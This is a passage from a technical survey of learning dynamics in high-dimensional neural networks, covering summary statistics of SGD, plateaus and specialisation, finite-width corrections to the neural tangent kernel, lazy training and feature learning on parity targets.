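Combining the two equations gives $d\varepsilon/d\tau = -\eta(2-\eta)\,\varepsilon$, so the error decays exponentially at rate $\eta(2-\eta)$. Without the $\eta^2$ term the rate would be $2\eta$, as under gradient flow.

| Learning rate η | Rate without the η² term | Actual rate | Examples needed to reduce the error 100-fold |
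|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 24d |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 6.1d |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.6d |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 6.1d |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | never |

The $\eta^2$ term comes from the finite learning rate. Noise from the random examples moves every coordinate of $w$ by an amount of order $\eta$ per unit of $\tau$. These moves largely cancel in $\hat m$, which depends only on the component of $w$ along one direction. But $q$ sums their squares over all $d$ coordinates, and these can't cancel because they are never negative. The term vanishes if $\eta$ goes to zero at fixed training time $\eta\tau$.

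With $\eta = 1$ and random starting weights, $\hat m$ reaches 0.632 at $\tau = 1$, with a standard deviation between runs of about $0.86/\sqrt d$, or 0.027 for $d = 1{,}000$ and 0.0027 for $d = 100{,}000$. The average error is close to 0.736 in every run. But the output at a fixed input has a standard deviation of 0.77 between runs, because the part of $w$ orthogonal to $w^*$ points in a different direction in each run. Two runs can therefore have almost the same average error and still give different outputs at most inputs.

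### Closed sets of statistics

A set of statistics is closed if their current values determine how fast each of them changes. The pair $(\hat m, q)$ is closed, but $q$ alone is not, because the equation for how $q$ changes contains $\hat m$. The overlap $\hat m$ is closed on its own but does not determine the error. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, therefore require summary statistics to be few and to predict the network's performance through a closed set of equations.

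With $m$ neurons and a target that depends on $k$ directions $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_k$, the overlaps are

$$Q_{jl} = \frac{w_j\cdot w_l}{d}, \qquad R_{jr} = \frac{w_j\cdot w^*_r}{d},$$

which makes $m(m+1)/2 + mk$ numbers. The overlaps among the target directions stay fixed, and if the output weights train too, they add another $m$ numbers. Write $u_j = w_j\cdot x/\sqrt d$ and $v_r = w^*_r\cdot x/\sqrt d$. For Gaussian $x$, these $m+k$ variables are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. With all output weights equal to 1 and $\delta_j = \sigma'(u_j)(y-f)$, the equations become

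$$\frac{dR_{jr}}{d\tau} = \eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_j v_r], \qquad \frac{dQ_{jl}}{d\tau} = \eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_j u_l+\delta_l u_j]+\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_j\delta_l].$$

Every average on the right depends only on $Q$, $R$ and the fixed target overlaps, so the set of equations is closed. This holds because the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the target involves only $k$ of those directions.

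Three neurons and three target directions have 15 overlaps, whether the input has 784 coordinates or a million. But the number of overlaps grows with the square of the width. A network of width 3,000 with the same target has 4.5 million overlaps, almost twice the 2.4 million hidden weights it needs for 784-pixel images.

### Plateaus and specialisation

Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* uses these equations to study networks of any fixed width. The activation function is $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, a smooth S-shaped curve for which the Gaussian averages have exact formulas. The target is a network of the same kind, with orthogonal weight vectors.

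With three neurons in each network and $\eta = 0.1$, the error first falls and then stays on a long plateau. On the plateau, all three neurons are nearly alike, and each has the same overlap with all three target neurons. For small $\eta$, the predicted overlap is $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$ and the predicted loss is 0.0203. This symmetric state is unstable. Tiny differences in the starting overlaps grow until each neuron specialises, meaning it aligns with one target neuron, and the error then falls to zero. The starting weights determine which neuron aligns with which target neuron, but the network computes the same function under all six assignments.

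At the growth rate Saad and Solla derive, the differences grow by a factor of $e$ every $22/\eta$ units of $\tau$. They chose starting overlaps below $10^{-12}$, which random weights would have only at an input dimension of about $10^{24}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, growing from $10^{-12}$ to order 1 takes $\tau \approx 6{,}000$, compared with about 750 from the typical overlap at $d = 1{,}000$. The plateau is real, but these small starting overlaps make it several times longer than it would be in practice.

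A larger learning rate shortens the plateau up to a limit. The network can reach zero error only if $\eta$ is below about $5.4/m$, to first order in $1/m$. If the network has fewer neurons than the target, error remains in proportion to the number of missing neurons.

### When runs still differ

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove a general theorem for any fixed number of statistics $u$. Apart from regularity conditions, the assumption is closure in the limit of large dimension. Over all weights with the same statistics, the average change of $u$ per unit of time must approach a function $h(u)$, and the covariance of its random changes must approach a function $\Sigma(u)$. The statistics of a run then converge to the solution of

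$$du = h(u)\,dt + \sqrt{\Sigma(u)}\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. If the step size shrinks faster than a critical rate, $1/d$ in the examples, then $\Sigma$ is zero and $h$ is the gradient-flow value. At the critical rate $h$ gains a correction, which in the one-neuron example is the $\eta^2$ term.

In all the examples Ben Arous and colleagues study, $\Sigma$ is zero for the natural statistics even at the critical rate, which leaves an ordinary differential equation. They call this the ballistic regime. The equation is deterministic, but runs with different starting values can still end differently. This happens in a noisy version of the XOR problem, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. A network with four hidden neurons has 22 statistics here: 4 output weights, 8 overlaps with the two directions of the square and 10 overlaps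 among the neurons. From random starting weights, training leads to a poor classifier with probability 29/32, and this probability goes to zero as the network widens. The outcome varies between runs because the starting output weights remain random even when $d$ is large.

The diffusive regime appears near a fixed point of the ballistic equations, after magnifying deviations from it. Suppose a network has to find a hidden direction in noisy $d\times d$ matrices with signal strength $\lambda$. At a random start, the overlap $\hat m$ with that direction is of order $1/\sqrt d$. With a step size of $1/d$, the magnified overlap $\tilde m = \sqrt d\,\hat m$ soon follows

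$$d\tilde m = 4(\lambda-1)\,\tilde m\,dt + 2\sqrt2\,dB .$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the overlap keeps returning to zero and the network learns nothing on this time scale. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the overlap grows exponentially from a random value, so the time it takes to become visible is also random.

The same thing happens in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering $w^*$ from the squares $(w^*\cdot x)^2/d$. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, reduce it to one number for a single neuron with squared activation and weights of fixed length. Without label noise, the equation is

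$$\frac{d\hat m}{d\tau} = 4\eta(1-6\eta)\,\hat m\,(1-\hat m^2).$$

Unlike the linear neuron, this one makes no progress if $\hat m$ is exactly zero. With $d = 3{,}000$ and the fastest learning rate, $\eta = 1/12$, the middle half of runs reach an absolute overlap of 0.5 after $20d$ to $28d$ examples. The typical time grows as $d\log d$ while the gap between these early and late runs stays near $8d$, so the relative spread shrinks only as $1/\log d$. This calculation includes the random start but leaves out the noise from sampling examples, which *Escaping mediocrity* found to have little effect on the escape time. Wider networks escape faster only by a constant factor.

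### Learning rate, dimension and width together

Label noise of variance $\Delta$ changes the equation for the linear neuron's error to $d\varepsilon/d\tau = -\eta(2-\eta)\varepsilon + \eta^2\Delta$. The error then levels off at $\eta\Delta/(2-\eta)$ instead of going to zero. In a network that averages over $m$ neurons, the noise term is smaller than the learning term by a factor of $\eta/m$, so this ratio controls the effect.

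*Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) scales the learning rate $\eta$ and the width $m$ as powers of the input dimension $d$. If $\eta/m$ goes to zero, the network learns the target perfectly even from noisy labels, but it needs about $d\,m/\eta$ examples. If $\eta/m$ stays constant, the error plateaus. If $\eta/m$ grows, but more slowly than $\sqrt d$, noise dominates and the overlaps with the target directions stay at their initial values. For faster growth, the theorem does not guarantee that the overlaps follow deterministic equations.

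Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, connect this picture with gradient flow and wide networks. With $t$ for training time, the gap between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most

$$e^{Ct}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{m\,d}} .$$

A small learning rate, a large dimension or a large width can make this small. If the learning rate goes to zero, the equations hold in any dimension, even $d = 5$, because the overlaps form a closed system under gradient flow whenever the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances. Dimension then matters only through the starting overlaps, which are of order $1/\sqrt d$ for random weights.

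Wide networks have too many overlaps to track, but most of them are redundant. Arnaboldi and colleagues split each neuron's weight vector into its overlaps with the $k$ target directions and a remainder. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, only the length of the remainder matters, which leaves $k+1$ numbers per neuron, or $m(k+1)$ in total. For width 3,000 and three target directions, this reduces 4.5 million overlaps to 12,000 numbers. The mean-field equation then describes a distribution over $k+1$ numbers instead of $d$. The bound on the error in the loss shrinks almost as $1/\sqrt m$ at a fixed training time.

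### Targets with many directions

The reduction to $k+1$ numbers per neuron no longer helps if the number of target directions grows with $d$. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, study a network and a target of equal width, both growing in proportion to $d$. They replace the list of overlaps by its moments,

$$Q_p = \frac1m\sum_{j,r}(\text{overlap of neurons } j \text{ and } r)^p,$$

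computed once between the network and the target and once within the network.

Early in training, the individual overlaps are approximately Gaussian. By Wick's theorem, the higher moments can then be written in terms of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, so four numbers are enough to predict the loss during this phase. The network first learns the linear part of the target, in about $d/\eta$ steps, and then the quadratic part, in about $d^2/\eta$ steps. For a quadratic activation function, the four numbers remain sufficient until the loss reaches zero.

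With ReLU or tanh they fail once neurons specialise, because a few overlaps become much larger than a Gaussian distribution allows. Zhou and colleagues can still predict when this happens. Let $r$ be the lowest degree above 2 in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. At a fixed learning rate, specialisation takes on the order of $m^{1+r/2}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, which gives $m^{2.5}$ for tanh and $m^3$ for ReLU. Simulations with test activation functions of degrees 3 to 6, at widths up to 560, agreed with the prediction. No small closed set of equations is known for the dynamics after specialisation.

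The situation is simpler when the target directions are orthogonal and differ in strength. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, show that a network learns each direction at its own, sharply defined time. If the strengths follow a power law, the drops in error from many individual directions add up to a smooth power-law decline in the total error. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) obtains power-law error curves for quadratic activation functions.

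### Other architectures and non-Gaussian inputs

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, also have a closed set of overlaps. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) study inputs with a fixed number of positions and many features at each. A filter that covers three positions needs 12 overlaps to describe how it learns a target filter that covers two. If each of four positions has its own filter, 102 overlaps are needed. The equations match a single simulated run with 1,000 features. When the positions are uncorrelated, sharing the filter speeds up learning by a factor of exactly the number of positions. The equations also apply to correlated positions, because a small, fixed matrix describes the correlations. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) proves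 a similar closure for training attention matrices, which relate the elements of a sequence to one another in a transformer.

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, prove that the ballistic equations stay the same when Gaussian inputs are replaced by other inputs with independent coordinates and the same means and variances. The starting weights and target vectors have to be spread over many coordinates, so that $w\cdot x$ is a sum of many small terms and the central limit theorem applies. For example, if the inputs are random signs and $w$ has only one non-zero coordinate, $(w\cdot x)^2$ is constant, whereas for a spread-out $w$ it varies almost as it would for Gaussian inputs. The diffusive limits depend on more than the first two moments, so the random behaviour near a fixed point can differ even when the ballistic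 equations agree.

### Data without equal variances

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Let coordinate $i$ of the input have variance $\lambda_i$, and train the linear neuron by gradient flow. The error of weight $i$ then decays at its own rate $\eta\lambda_i$. With the weighted errors

$$\varepsilon_p = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i^p\,(w_i-w^*_i)^2,$$

the average squared error is $\varepsilon_1$, and its equation is

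$$\frac{d\varepsilon_1}{d\tau} = -2\eta\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon_2}{d\tau} = -2\eta\,\varepsilon_3,$$

and so on. Each equation introduces a new statistic. If the variances take only two values, two statistics are enough, but if all $d$ variances differ, closing the equations takes $d$ of them.

When the coordinates have unequal variances, the error falls faster early in training but more slowly later. Suppose half of the coordinates have variance 1.9 and half have variance 0.1, and all weights start with errors of the same typical size. At training time 1, 6% of the squared error remains, compared with 14% if all variances are 1. At training time 5, 1.8% remains, compared with 0.005% if all variances are 1.

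Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, find the same pattern in phase retrieval when the variances fall as a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. They chose this law because the variances of images and text embeddings decline in a similar way. Two overlaps, now weighted by the variances, still determine the loss at any moment, but their rates of change depend on an infinite hierarchy of overlaps weighted by higher powers of the variances. With equal variances, each halving of the overlaps' distance from their final values takes the same amount of extra time. For $a = 2$, the bound they prove on the total time grows about 16-fold with each halving. They obtain explicit results with a different approximation for each phase of training.

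Statistics can concentrate even when no small set of them determines its own evolution. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each input coordinate's effective weight is the product of two trained weights. At a fixed learning rate, the error curves of different runs approach one deterministic curve as the dimension grows. Computing that curve requires a partial differential equation, which tracks a whole function through training instead of a few overlaps.

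Training repeatedly on the same examples causes a similar difficulty, even if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances. The equations then depend on the variance of the training examples, and a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. With $2d$ examples, the variances along the principal directions of the training set range from about 0.09 to 2.9 for large $d$, so the linear neuron again needs a hierarchy of equations. Reuse also makes successive weight updates correlated. Sollich and Barber explain that additional order parameters can account for these correlations in linear networks. For nonlinear neurons and a training set whose size is proportional to $d$, Coolen and Saad (2000) find in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* that the weighted sums $w_j\cdot x$ no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, so their covariances alone do not determine the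 averages in the equations.

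## Where the linearised approximation fails

The Gaussian formulas for trained networks assume that the tangent kernel keeps its initial value during training. The accuracy of this assumption depends on the output scale, the width, the loss and the step size. Even when the kernel stays exactly fixed, the network needs far too many examples to learn some targets.

### Output scale

Large width is only one way to make training nearly linear. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), show that almost any smooth model trains this way if its output starts near zero and a large enough constant multiplies it. Even a model with a single weight can do so. Let

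$$f = \alpha\,(w^2-1)$$

start at $w=1$, where the output is zero, and let the target be 1. Training then has to raise $w^2$ to $1+1/\alpha$. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative $4\alpha^2w^2$, so it grows by the same factor, $1+1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ it doubles. With $\alpha=100$ it grows by 1%, and the linear approximation is accurate.

The general criterion compares two effects of one gradient step. On a single example, the step lowers the loss by a fraction of about $2\eta\,\|\nabla f\|^2$. It also changes the gradient, by a fraction of at most $\eta\,|f-y|\,\|\nabla^2f\|$, where $\|\nabla^2f\|$ is the largest curvature of the output in any direction of weight space. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradient has changed much. Leaving out the factor 2, this requires

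$$\kappa = \frac{|f-y|\,\|\nabla^2f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2} \ll 1$$

at the start. In the one-weight model $\kappa = 1/(2\alpha)$.

The width does not appear in $\kappa$ and matters only through the gradient and the curvature. Under 1/√m scaling the squared gradient is the tangent kernel, which is of order 1, and the curvature is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so $\kappa$ shrinks as the network widens. Under 1/m scaling both are of order $1/m$, and $\kappa$ stays of order 1 at every width. For a general scale factor $s_m$ and neurons whose contributions start with mean zero, Chizat and colleagues bound the average of $\kappa$ by a constant times

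$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,s_m}.$$

With any scale $m^{-\gamma}$ where $\gamma<1$, training becomes lazy as the width $m$ grows, though perhaps not at a practical width. For $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 neurons, the second term, $m^{\gamma-1}$, is still about 0.4.

The constant $\alpha$ also multiplies the initial output, so the output has to start near zero. Otherwise, the error $|f-y|$ grows with $\alpha$, and $\kappa$ levels off instead of vanishing.

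Chizat and colleagues tested how laziness affects the test error by training two-layer ReLU networks of width 50 to imitate a network with three neurons, using 1,000 training points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. They drew the starting weights with standard deviation $\tau$ and paired the neurons so that the initial output was zero. Doubling $\tau$ multiplies the output of such a network by four, so a larger $\tau$ makes training lazier at the same width. The test loss rose with $\tau$ until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test loss during each run, to check that training for too long did not cause the poor results.

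In a version with two-dimensional inputs, the neurons turned towards the three directions of the target network at $\tau=0.1$ but hardly moved at $\tau=2$. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the difference was not visible in the training error.

Another experiment varied the width m up to about 1,000. Under 1/√m scaling, the test loss rose as the network widened, while under 1/m scaling it stayed close to zero. Adding neurons therefore hurt here only because it makes training lazier under 1/√m scaling.

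### How the kernel drifts at finite width

At finite width, the tangent kernel changes as the weights move. Under gradient flow its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Theta_m(x,x') = -\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P O_3(x,x',x_i)\,e_i, \qquad O_3(x,x',x'') = \nabla\Theta_m(x,x')\cdot\nabla f(x''),$$

where $e_i$ is again the error on training example $i$. The quantity $O_3$ changes too, at a rate that depends on $O_4 = \nabla O_3\cdot\nabla f$, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, and Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, both derived this chain of equations.

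The chain is useful because its later members are small. In a two-layer network $\Theta_m$ is an average over neurons, and each component of $\nabla f$ has a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so $O_3$ is $1/\sqrt m$ times another average over neurons. The terms in that average mostly cancel, as they do in the second-order term of the expansion, so $O_3$ is of order $1/m$. $O_4$ has one more factor $1/\sqrt m$, but its terms do not cancel, so it is also of order $1/m$. By the same reasoning, $O_5$ is of order $1/m^2$.

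Over any fixed training time, the kernel therefore drifts by order $1/m$, which explains why Lee and colleagues measured a smaller drift than the upper bound in their theorem. Huang and Yau prove that the rate of change is at most of order $(1+t)/m$, up to powers of $\log m$, for networks of any fixed depth with smooth activation functions. Dyer and Gur-Ari derive the exponents from a general counting rule, which they prove for one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and conjecture for deeper networks. In simulations with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the average that sets the kernel's initial rate of change scaled as the width to the power $-0.98$ for linear, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh networks, close to the predicted $-1$. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, later work by Aitken and Gur-Ari aims to prove the rule for polynomial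 activation functions.

For the linear network with one training input $x=(1,0)$, now under 1/√m scaling, the chain closes by itself. Its $O_3$ at the training input is exactly $4f/m$, so

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f-y), \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = -\frac4m\,f\,(f-y).$$

Dividing one equation by the other shows that $\Theta^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant during training. A run that starts with kernel $\Theta_0$ and output $f_0$ therefore ends with

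$$\Theta_\infty = \sqrt{\Theta_0^2+\frac{4\,(y^2-f_0^2)}{m}} .$$

With 1,000 neurons, $\Theta_0=2$, $f_0=0$ and a target of 1, the kernel grows by 0.001, far less than its standard deviation of 0.063 across random initialisations. With a target of 30, it grows from 2 to 2.76. When the initial output is zero, the growth depends on the target $y$ and the width $m$ only through $y^2/m$, so raising the target has the same effect as narrowing the network.

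### How the drift affects the mean and covariance

In the infinite-width limit, the mean output follows an equation that contains only the mean output. At finite width this is no longer true. Averaging the equation for $f$ over runs gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb E[f] = -\mathbb E[\Theta]\,\big(\mathbb E[f]-y\big) - \mathrm{Cov}(\Theta,f).$$

The covariance between the kernel and the output vanishes only if the kernel is the same in every run. The equation for this covariance contains averages of products of three factors, such as $\Theta^2f$, and the equations for those averages contain averages of products of four. The equation for the variance of the output also contains the average of $\Theta f^2$. Determining the mean and covariance of the outputs exactly would therefore require tracking all the joint cumulants of outputs and kernels.

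For wide networks we can stop early. Before training, a joint cumulant of $n$ outputs and $k$ kernel entries is at most of order

$$m^{1-n/2-k},$$

by the same addition over independent neurons that gives the cumulants of untrained outputs. To order $1/m$, the additional cumulants are the variances and covariances of kernel entries, the joint cumulant of two outputs with one kernel entry, and the fourth cumulant of the outputs. The sixth cumulant of the outputs is of order $1/m^2$, so it drops out. In the chain for the kernel, Dyer and Gur-Ari likewise drop $O_5$ and everything after it, which leaves $O_4$ constant. For one training input, the kernel then changes by

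$$\Theta_t-\Theta_0 \approx -O_3\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + O_4\int_0^t e(s)\int_0^s e(r)\,dr\,ds,$$

where $O_3$ and $O_4$ have their starting values and $e(s)$ is the error in the fixed-kernel solution. For the linear network with $\Theta_0=2$, this gives a total change of $(y^2-f_0^2)/m$, in agreement with the exact formula to this order. Dyer and Gur-Ari insert the changed kernel into the equation for the outputs to get the $1/m$ correction there too.

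These corrections are random. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) points out that at higher orders the kernel changes over time and varies between runs, and that even the first correction to training requires derivatives of the kernel.

At finite width the labels affect the covariance as well as the mean. In the linear network, the variance of the trained output at an orthogonal test input equals the average of the squared output weights over neurons and runs. This average is about

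$$1+\frac{y^2-1}{2m},$$

because fitting a larger target makes the weights grow. With 1,000 neurons and a target of 10, the variance is 1.05 instead of 1.

### More data and longer training

The size of the corrections depends on how far the weights move during training, and fitting more examples moves them further. Suppose a ReLU network has 10,000 neurons and zero initial output, and the training inputs are orthogonal with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. In the linearised theory, fitting 10 examples changes a typical output weight by 0.02, while fitting 1,000 changes it by 0.22. The output weights start with a standard deviation of 1, so in the second case the products of weight changes may no longer be negligible. The movement grows roughly as $\sqrt{P/m}$, where $P$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the number of neurons, so a larger dataset can require a wider network.

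Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition that takes the data into account. Let $J$ be the matrix of output gradients, with one row per training input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ its smallest singular value, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_m$ on those inputs. Let $D$ be the distance that the weights travel in the linearised model, and suppose that $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If

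$$L\,D \le \tfrac14\,\sigma_{\min},$$

there are weights near the linearised solution that fit the training data exactly. Additional examples usually increase $D$ and lower $\sigma_{\min}$. For the one-weight model with target 1 the condition is $\alpha\ge2$.

The kernel's drift also depends on training time. Huang and Yau's bound on the kernel's rate of change grows with $t$, so the corresponding bound on the total drift grows as $t^2/m$. Chizat and colleagues find the same quadratic growth in a general bound for squared error, where $t$ corresponds to the number of steps. If the errors decay exponentially, the kernel stops drifting once they have died out, but it can keep drifting for a long time if the errors decay slowly in some directions.

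Huang and Yau combine both effects. Fitting $P$ examples takes a training time of order $P$ if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays fixed. By then, the error from holding the kernel at its starting value is at most of order $P^{7/2}/m$, up to logarithms. If the kernel is allowed to change while $O_3$ is held constant, the error is at most of order $P^{9/2}/m^{3/2}$. These bounds guarantee accuracy once $m$ is well above $P^{7/2}$ and $P^3$ respectively. For 1,000 examples, these widths are about 30 billion and 1 billion, leaving out constants. Real networks need far fewer neurons, so the result is useful mainly because it shows that each further equation in the chain lowers the width needed for the guarantee.

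Corrections in powers of $1/m$ may also miss sudden changes. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) analyses two-layer networks under noisy gradient training that samples from a Bayesian posterior. Its equations reduce to kernel regression at infinite width, but at finite width they predict that the neurons align abruptly with the target when the noise is low enough or there are enough examples. The basic theory predicts roughly where this transition occurs but underestimates how much the test error falls after it.

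### Cross-entropy without a penalty

With cross-entropy and targets of exactly 0 and 1, the logits grow without limit and eventually take the weights out of the linear regime. For a single example, a single logit $z$ that starts at zero and a tangent kernel of 1, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z+e^z = t+1 .$$

The logit is 4.6 at training time 100 and 9.2 at training time 10,000, so it grows only like the logarithm of time.

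The usual proof that the weights stay close to their starting values fails for cross-entropy loss. For training without a penalty on weight movement, the theorem of Plenk and colleagues requires the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs to be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining loss. This condition makes the loss fall exponentially and keeps the total movement of the weights finite. Squared error satisfies it. For cross-entropy at a large logit $z$, the loss is about $e^{-z}$ and the squared gradient about $e^{-2z}$, so the ratio of squared gradient to loss goes to zero as $z$ grows. Label smoothing restores the condition, and a penalty on weight movement makes it unnecessary.

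The failure takes longer to appear in wider networks. In the linear network, $\Theta^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant for any loss, so a kernel that starts at 2 with zero output has doubled when the logit reaches $\sqrt{3m}$. With 30 neurons, this logit is 9.5 and is reached after a training time of about 3,600. With 1,000 neurons, it is 55 and the training time is about $10^{23}$. For a single easy example, a moderately wide network therefore stays in the linear regime for any realistic training time, although the approximation eventually fails at any finite width.

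Real datasets also contain hard examples, such as similar inputs with different labels. To give two inputs 5 degrees apart logits of $z$ and $-z$, a ReLU network's weights have to move about 11 times as far as they would to give a single input a logit of $z$. The approximation therefore fails sooner as the logits of such pairs grow, which is consistent with the kernel growth that Plenk and colleagues observed on MNIST.

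### One large gradient step

A learning rate above the stability threshold can change the kernel through a catapult, but a kernel can also change usefully in a single step. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), by Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, shows this for a two-layer network when the width $m$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $P$ grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target $\sigma_*(\beta\cdot x)$ is a nonlinear function of one hidden direction, the unit vector $\beta$. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights and then fits the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

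With this much data, many fixed kernels can learn only the linear part of the target. These include the two kernels of the untrained network and all smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product or the distance between inputs. For $\sigma_*=\mathrm{erf}$, the target has variance 0.465, and the best linear prediction leaves an error of 0.040. None of these kernels can get below this, however large the fixed ratio $P/d$ is. Learning more than the linear part would take on the order of $d^2$ examples.

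The gradient step moves every neuron along almost the same direction. Early in training, the gradient for neuron $j$ is approximately its output weight $a_j$ times the average of $y_ix_i$ over the examples, and that average points roughly along the hidden direction $\beta$. The step size therefore determines how far $w_j$ moves along $\beta$. If the step is small, $w_j$ shifts by about $1/\sqrt m$ of its length, or 3% for 1,000 neurons. Ba and colleagues prove that even this small shift lowers the test error, but not below the limit for fixed kernels.

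With a learning rate $\sqrt m$ times larger, the shift is comparable to the whole length of $w_j$. A neuron then computes $\sigma(\kappa u+z)$, where $u=\beta\cdot x$ is the hidden variable, $\kappa$ is the shift and $z$ is approximately standard normal noise from the other input directions. Averaging many neurons with nearly the same shift removes the noise. For $\sigma=\mathrm{erf}$ the average is

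$$\mathbb E_z[\mathrm{erf}(\kappa u+z)] = \mathrm{erf}\big(\kappa u/\sqrt3\big),$$

which equals the target when $\kappa=\sqrt3$. Because the output weights start as Gaussian numbers, some neurons always receive about the right shift, and ridge regression can select them. The test error is then at most of order $d/P$, so it goes below 0.040 once there are enough examples per dimension.

The output weights in this network start with variance $1/m$, and the sum is multiplied by a further $1/\sqrt m$, which together amount to $1/m$ scaling. The large step is therefore an ordinary training step for mean-field networks, and the small one is unusually short. The improvement also depends on a good match between activation function and target. Ba and colleagues prove it when both are erf or both are tanh, and expect that other pairs usually need more than one step.

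### A target that fixed kernels learn slowly

Suppose each input has $d$ coordinates, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of $k$ of them. This target, called a parity, is $+1$ if an even number of the chosen coordinates are negative. The network has to learn which $k$ coordinates the target depends on.

A short argument shows why this is hard for any fixed kernel. After $P$ examples, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the $P$ functions $\Theta(\cdot,x_i)$, so its predictions lie in a space of at most $P$ dimensions. There are $\binom dk$ possible parities, and on uniformly random inputs they are all uncorrelated with one another. A space of $P$ dimensions can contain only $P$ such functions completely, or small parts of many. Averaged over the choice of coordinates, the share of the target that the kernel can capture is therefore at most

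$$\frac{P}{\binom dk}.$$

For $d=100$ and $k=4$ there are 3,921,225 parities, so capturing half of the target takes about two million examples. A wider network does not help, because the bound does not depend on width.

Yet a tiny network can compute this target. Let $s$ be the sum of the four relevant coordinates. The parity is $+1$ at $s=-4$, 0 and 4, and $-1$ at $s=-2$ and 2. With $[z]_+$ for $\max(0,z)$, it equals

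$$2-[s+5]_++2\,[s+2]_+-2\,[s]_++2\,[s-2]_+ ,$$

which takes four ReLU neurons with biases and a constant. Each of them ignores the other 96 coordinates. Untrained neurons weight all coordinates alike on average, and in linearised training they stay that way.

Göring, Nam and colleagues argue in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* that networks with feature learning do not need about $d^k$ examples, because training makes the weights on relevant coordinates much larger than the others. They call this "input feature selection" and derive it for noisy gradient training. The kernel then measures similarity mainly on the relevant coordinates, so the argument against fixed kernels no longer applies, because it assumed that the functions $\Theta(\cdot,x_i)$ were chosen without using the labels.

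### The two infinite-width limits in Bayesian learning

The parity example does not show how much a network can learn in the mean-field limit. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) answers this question for Bayesian learning, where the trained network is drawn at random from a distribution instead of found by gradient descent. That distribution is the prior, which is the starting distribution of the weights, reweighted by $e^{-\beta\hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the training error and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count.

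The theorem covers targets whose input coordinates are $+1$ or $-1$, and networks with fixed depth and a bounded activation function. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input dimension $d$. Under 1/m scaling, the infinitely wide network learns a target from polynomially many examples exactly when some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute the target with error that goes to zero. This equivalence fails under 1/√m scaling, because the Bayesian version of that limit is regression with the fixed output kernel $K$. Learning parities on a growing number of coordinates with this kernel requires more than polynomially many examples.

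The proof measures the complexity of a target by how rarely a random network fits it:

$$s = -\frac1m\,\log\,\mathrm{Prob}\big(\text{error of a random network}\le\varepsilon\big)$$

for large $m$. If a small network computes the target, a wide one can imitate it by giving every neuron weights close to those of one of the small network's neurons. Suppose a random neuron lands close enough to its assigned weights with probability $p$. All $m$ neurons then do so with probability $p^m$, and $s$ is at most $-\log p$, whatever the width. In the opposite direction, Vaintrob and Hänni sample polynomially many neurons from the infinitely wide trained network and obtain a small network with nearly the same output at every input. In networks with several hidden layers, they keep the few directions in which the neurons carry information from the data and replace the rest with fresh noise from the prior.

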